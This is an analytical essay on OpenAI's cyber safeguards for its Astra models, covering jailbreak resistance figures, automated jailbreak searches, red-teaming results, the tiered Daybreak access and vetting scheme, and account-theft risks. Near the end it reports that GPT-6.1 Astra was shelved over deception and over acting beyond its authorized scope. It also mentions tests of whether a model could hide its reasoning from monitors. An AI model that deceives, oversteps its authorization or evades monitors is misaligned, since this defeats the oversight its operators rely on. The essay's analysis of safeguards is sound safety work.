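In OpenAI's main result, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are for the model alone, without classifiers. The comparison favors Astra because automated attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI partly guarded against this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

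A refusal rate is a poor measure of how well a model resists a persistent attacker, so OpenAI's second test is more informative. In that test, an attacker adapted over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

The improvement seems to come mostly from the model. OpenAI reports that its reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, for which the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal cyber jailbreak. But OpenAI had added the activation classifiers since then, and they may account for some of the improvement.

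When OpenAI attacked the whole system, old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them no longer produced successful exploits on its benchmark. But automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and said it was still testing them. It did not publish how many jailbreaks the searches found or how long each took to find. The searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, so an outsider would have taken longer to find the same jailbreaks.

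Four private red-teaming companies could see which safeguard layer had blocked them, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden help without badly weakening the model. This is encouraging, but nobody can work out what discovery rate the result rules out without knowing how many hours the companies spent testing.

The system card's account of this red-teaming also includes no results from the UK AI Security Institute, whose experts reportedly found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. The institute did examine Astra before release, but the published results cover only whether the model could hide its reasoning from monitors. The public case that Astra's safeguards were sufficient therefore lacks results from the most successful known attackers of OpenAI's safeguards.

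### Daybreak and its tiers

OpenAI calls its program for defenders Daybreak. The public version of Astra will review code for flaws, but The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that this version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the company's first tier. For simulated attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some restrictions remain under Blue, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

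At launch, OpenAI gave these abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Blue. A later version of OpenAI's Daybreak help page, which already lists models from November, is more restrictive:

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, rated High | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
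| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, rated Critical | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

For these models, the division between Blue and Red matches that between High and Critical. The threshold OpenAI wrote to decide whether it could release a model now also helps determine which customers get the model's full abilities.

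GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is a version of Astra trained for authorized security research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI first offered it to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to all of them within weeks. The onboarding guide still requires separate approval for it.

### How OpenAI vets users

An organisation applies by filling in a form. Persona, an identity-checking company, then verifies the business, and OpenAI separately checks its eligibility and suitability. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, approval for Blue does not carry over to Red. Red customers must also use single sign-on, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API must by default come from approved network addresses.

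Individuals verify their identity and can apply only for Blue. OpenAI considers the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and says that no purchase or contract guarantees access. It also restricts organisations and countries that it considers high-risk.

OpenAI tries to guard against stolen accounts as well as dishonest applicants. It told individual members to protect their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey by September 1, and SecurityBrief US reports that those who did not would return to ordinary access. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* lets organisations instead attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing.

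An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. If 10,000 people apply, 20 of them are criminals, and vetting catches 90% of the criminals, two get in. If vetting also wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, it turns away 499 defenders and approves 9,481. If thieves then take over one in a thousand approved accounts each year, they gain about nine accounts a year, compared with the two criminals who passed vetting. Hardware keys might prevent those thefts, but better background checks would not.

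### When a trusted account is abused

OpenAI forbids trusted users from testing systems without authorization, exceeding the authorization they have, or passing their access to customers. If monitoring raises concerns about an account, OpenAI may watch it more closely, apply stricter blocking, remove its access to advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI describes these measures for accounts in general and does not set out a separate penalty for trusted ones.

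Abuse is probably harder to detect on a trusted account, because professional red-teamers routinely make repeated attempts to chain exploits, which would look suspicious from a member of the public. The same work is abuse if the target's owner hasn't agreed to it, and the conversation may not show whether they have. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added checks that the model's behaviour matches the user's authorization. It also limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, even for approved customers.

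The potential damage is considerable. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. Without the public guardrails, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The test does not show how much of that ability a Red customer gets.

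### How restricted access changes the condition

Restricted access lets a company release a model to a limited group of users when its safeguards are not good enough for the public. Which abilities each user gets then depends on the safeguards, and a failed test may lead to a smaller launch instead of none.

The main argument for restricted access is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, and need them first. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high-severity. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that Mozilla has started releasing fixes. If OpenAI had kept the model to itself until its safeguards were good enough for general release, outside defenders would have lost that help.

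Restricted access also makes strict public safeguards easier to keep. If every security professional had to use the public version, their complaints would push OpenAI to loosen its safeguards. When most of them have another way to do their work, OpenAI can keep a wide safety margin like the one on Fable 5.

The arrangement is less fair to defenders who work alone. Independent researchers can't apply for Red, so they have no ordinary way to get reduced refusals from Astra, however skilled or trustworthy they are. OpenAI's onboarding guide also excludes security services sold to outside customers, and the help page sends companies with such products to a separate partner program. Large companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were among the first users of GPT-6 Cyber, while a small hospital may lack the staff to use it even if it qualifies. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion program to subsidize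 access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, which partly addresses the unfairness but does little for independent researchers.

Vetting has also been unreliable. In August, some approved users lost Daybreak Blue and had to verify themselves again. One of them wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that he was found ineligible this time, after more than a month of access. OpenAI admitted the disruption was its error, but said it would judge the new applications under its current requirements and did not promise to restore anyone's access.

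If the user's account is accurate, OpenAI's process gave opposite answers about the same person within weeks, so either the requirements had changed or one of the answers was wrong. A defender investigating a break-in can't plan around such unpredictable answers. A few forum posts aren't enough to establish how often users received conflicting answers.

These objections support better vetting and a proper appeals process more than they support abandoning restricted access. The independent researcher would be no better off if everyone got the public version, and releasing the less guarded version to everyone would also help attackers. Expanding access after a small launch is a greater danger to the release condition, because each new group of customers adds accounts that criminals can steal. Evidence that justified access for 50 organisations may therefore not justify it for 5,000.

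### Later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He credits the company with reporting the problem plainly, but notes that the adjustment only partly solved it.

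OpenAI thus released a model that was more capable of cyberattacks and less resistant to jailbreaks than an earlier one. This may be consistent with its framework, which allows other safeguards to make up for weaker jailbreak resistance. Outsiders can't easily judge whether those safeguards fully did so.

In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, having planned to release it in October. Reports attributed the decision to deception and to the model exceeding its authorized scope, and did not mention weak resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's list of Daybreak models includes GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

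If those reports are right, OpenAI held the model back over the second of the two dangers, unauthorized action by the model itself. Restricted access helps much less with that danger, because vetting customers for honesty doesn't keep the model within its instructions. Giving a security team access might even make the consequences worse, because the team would be using the model on real networks.
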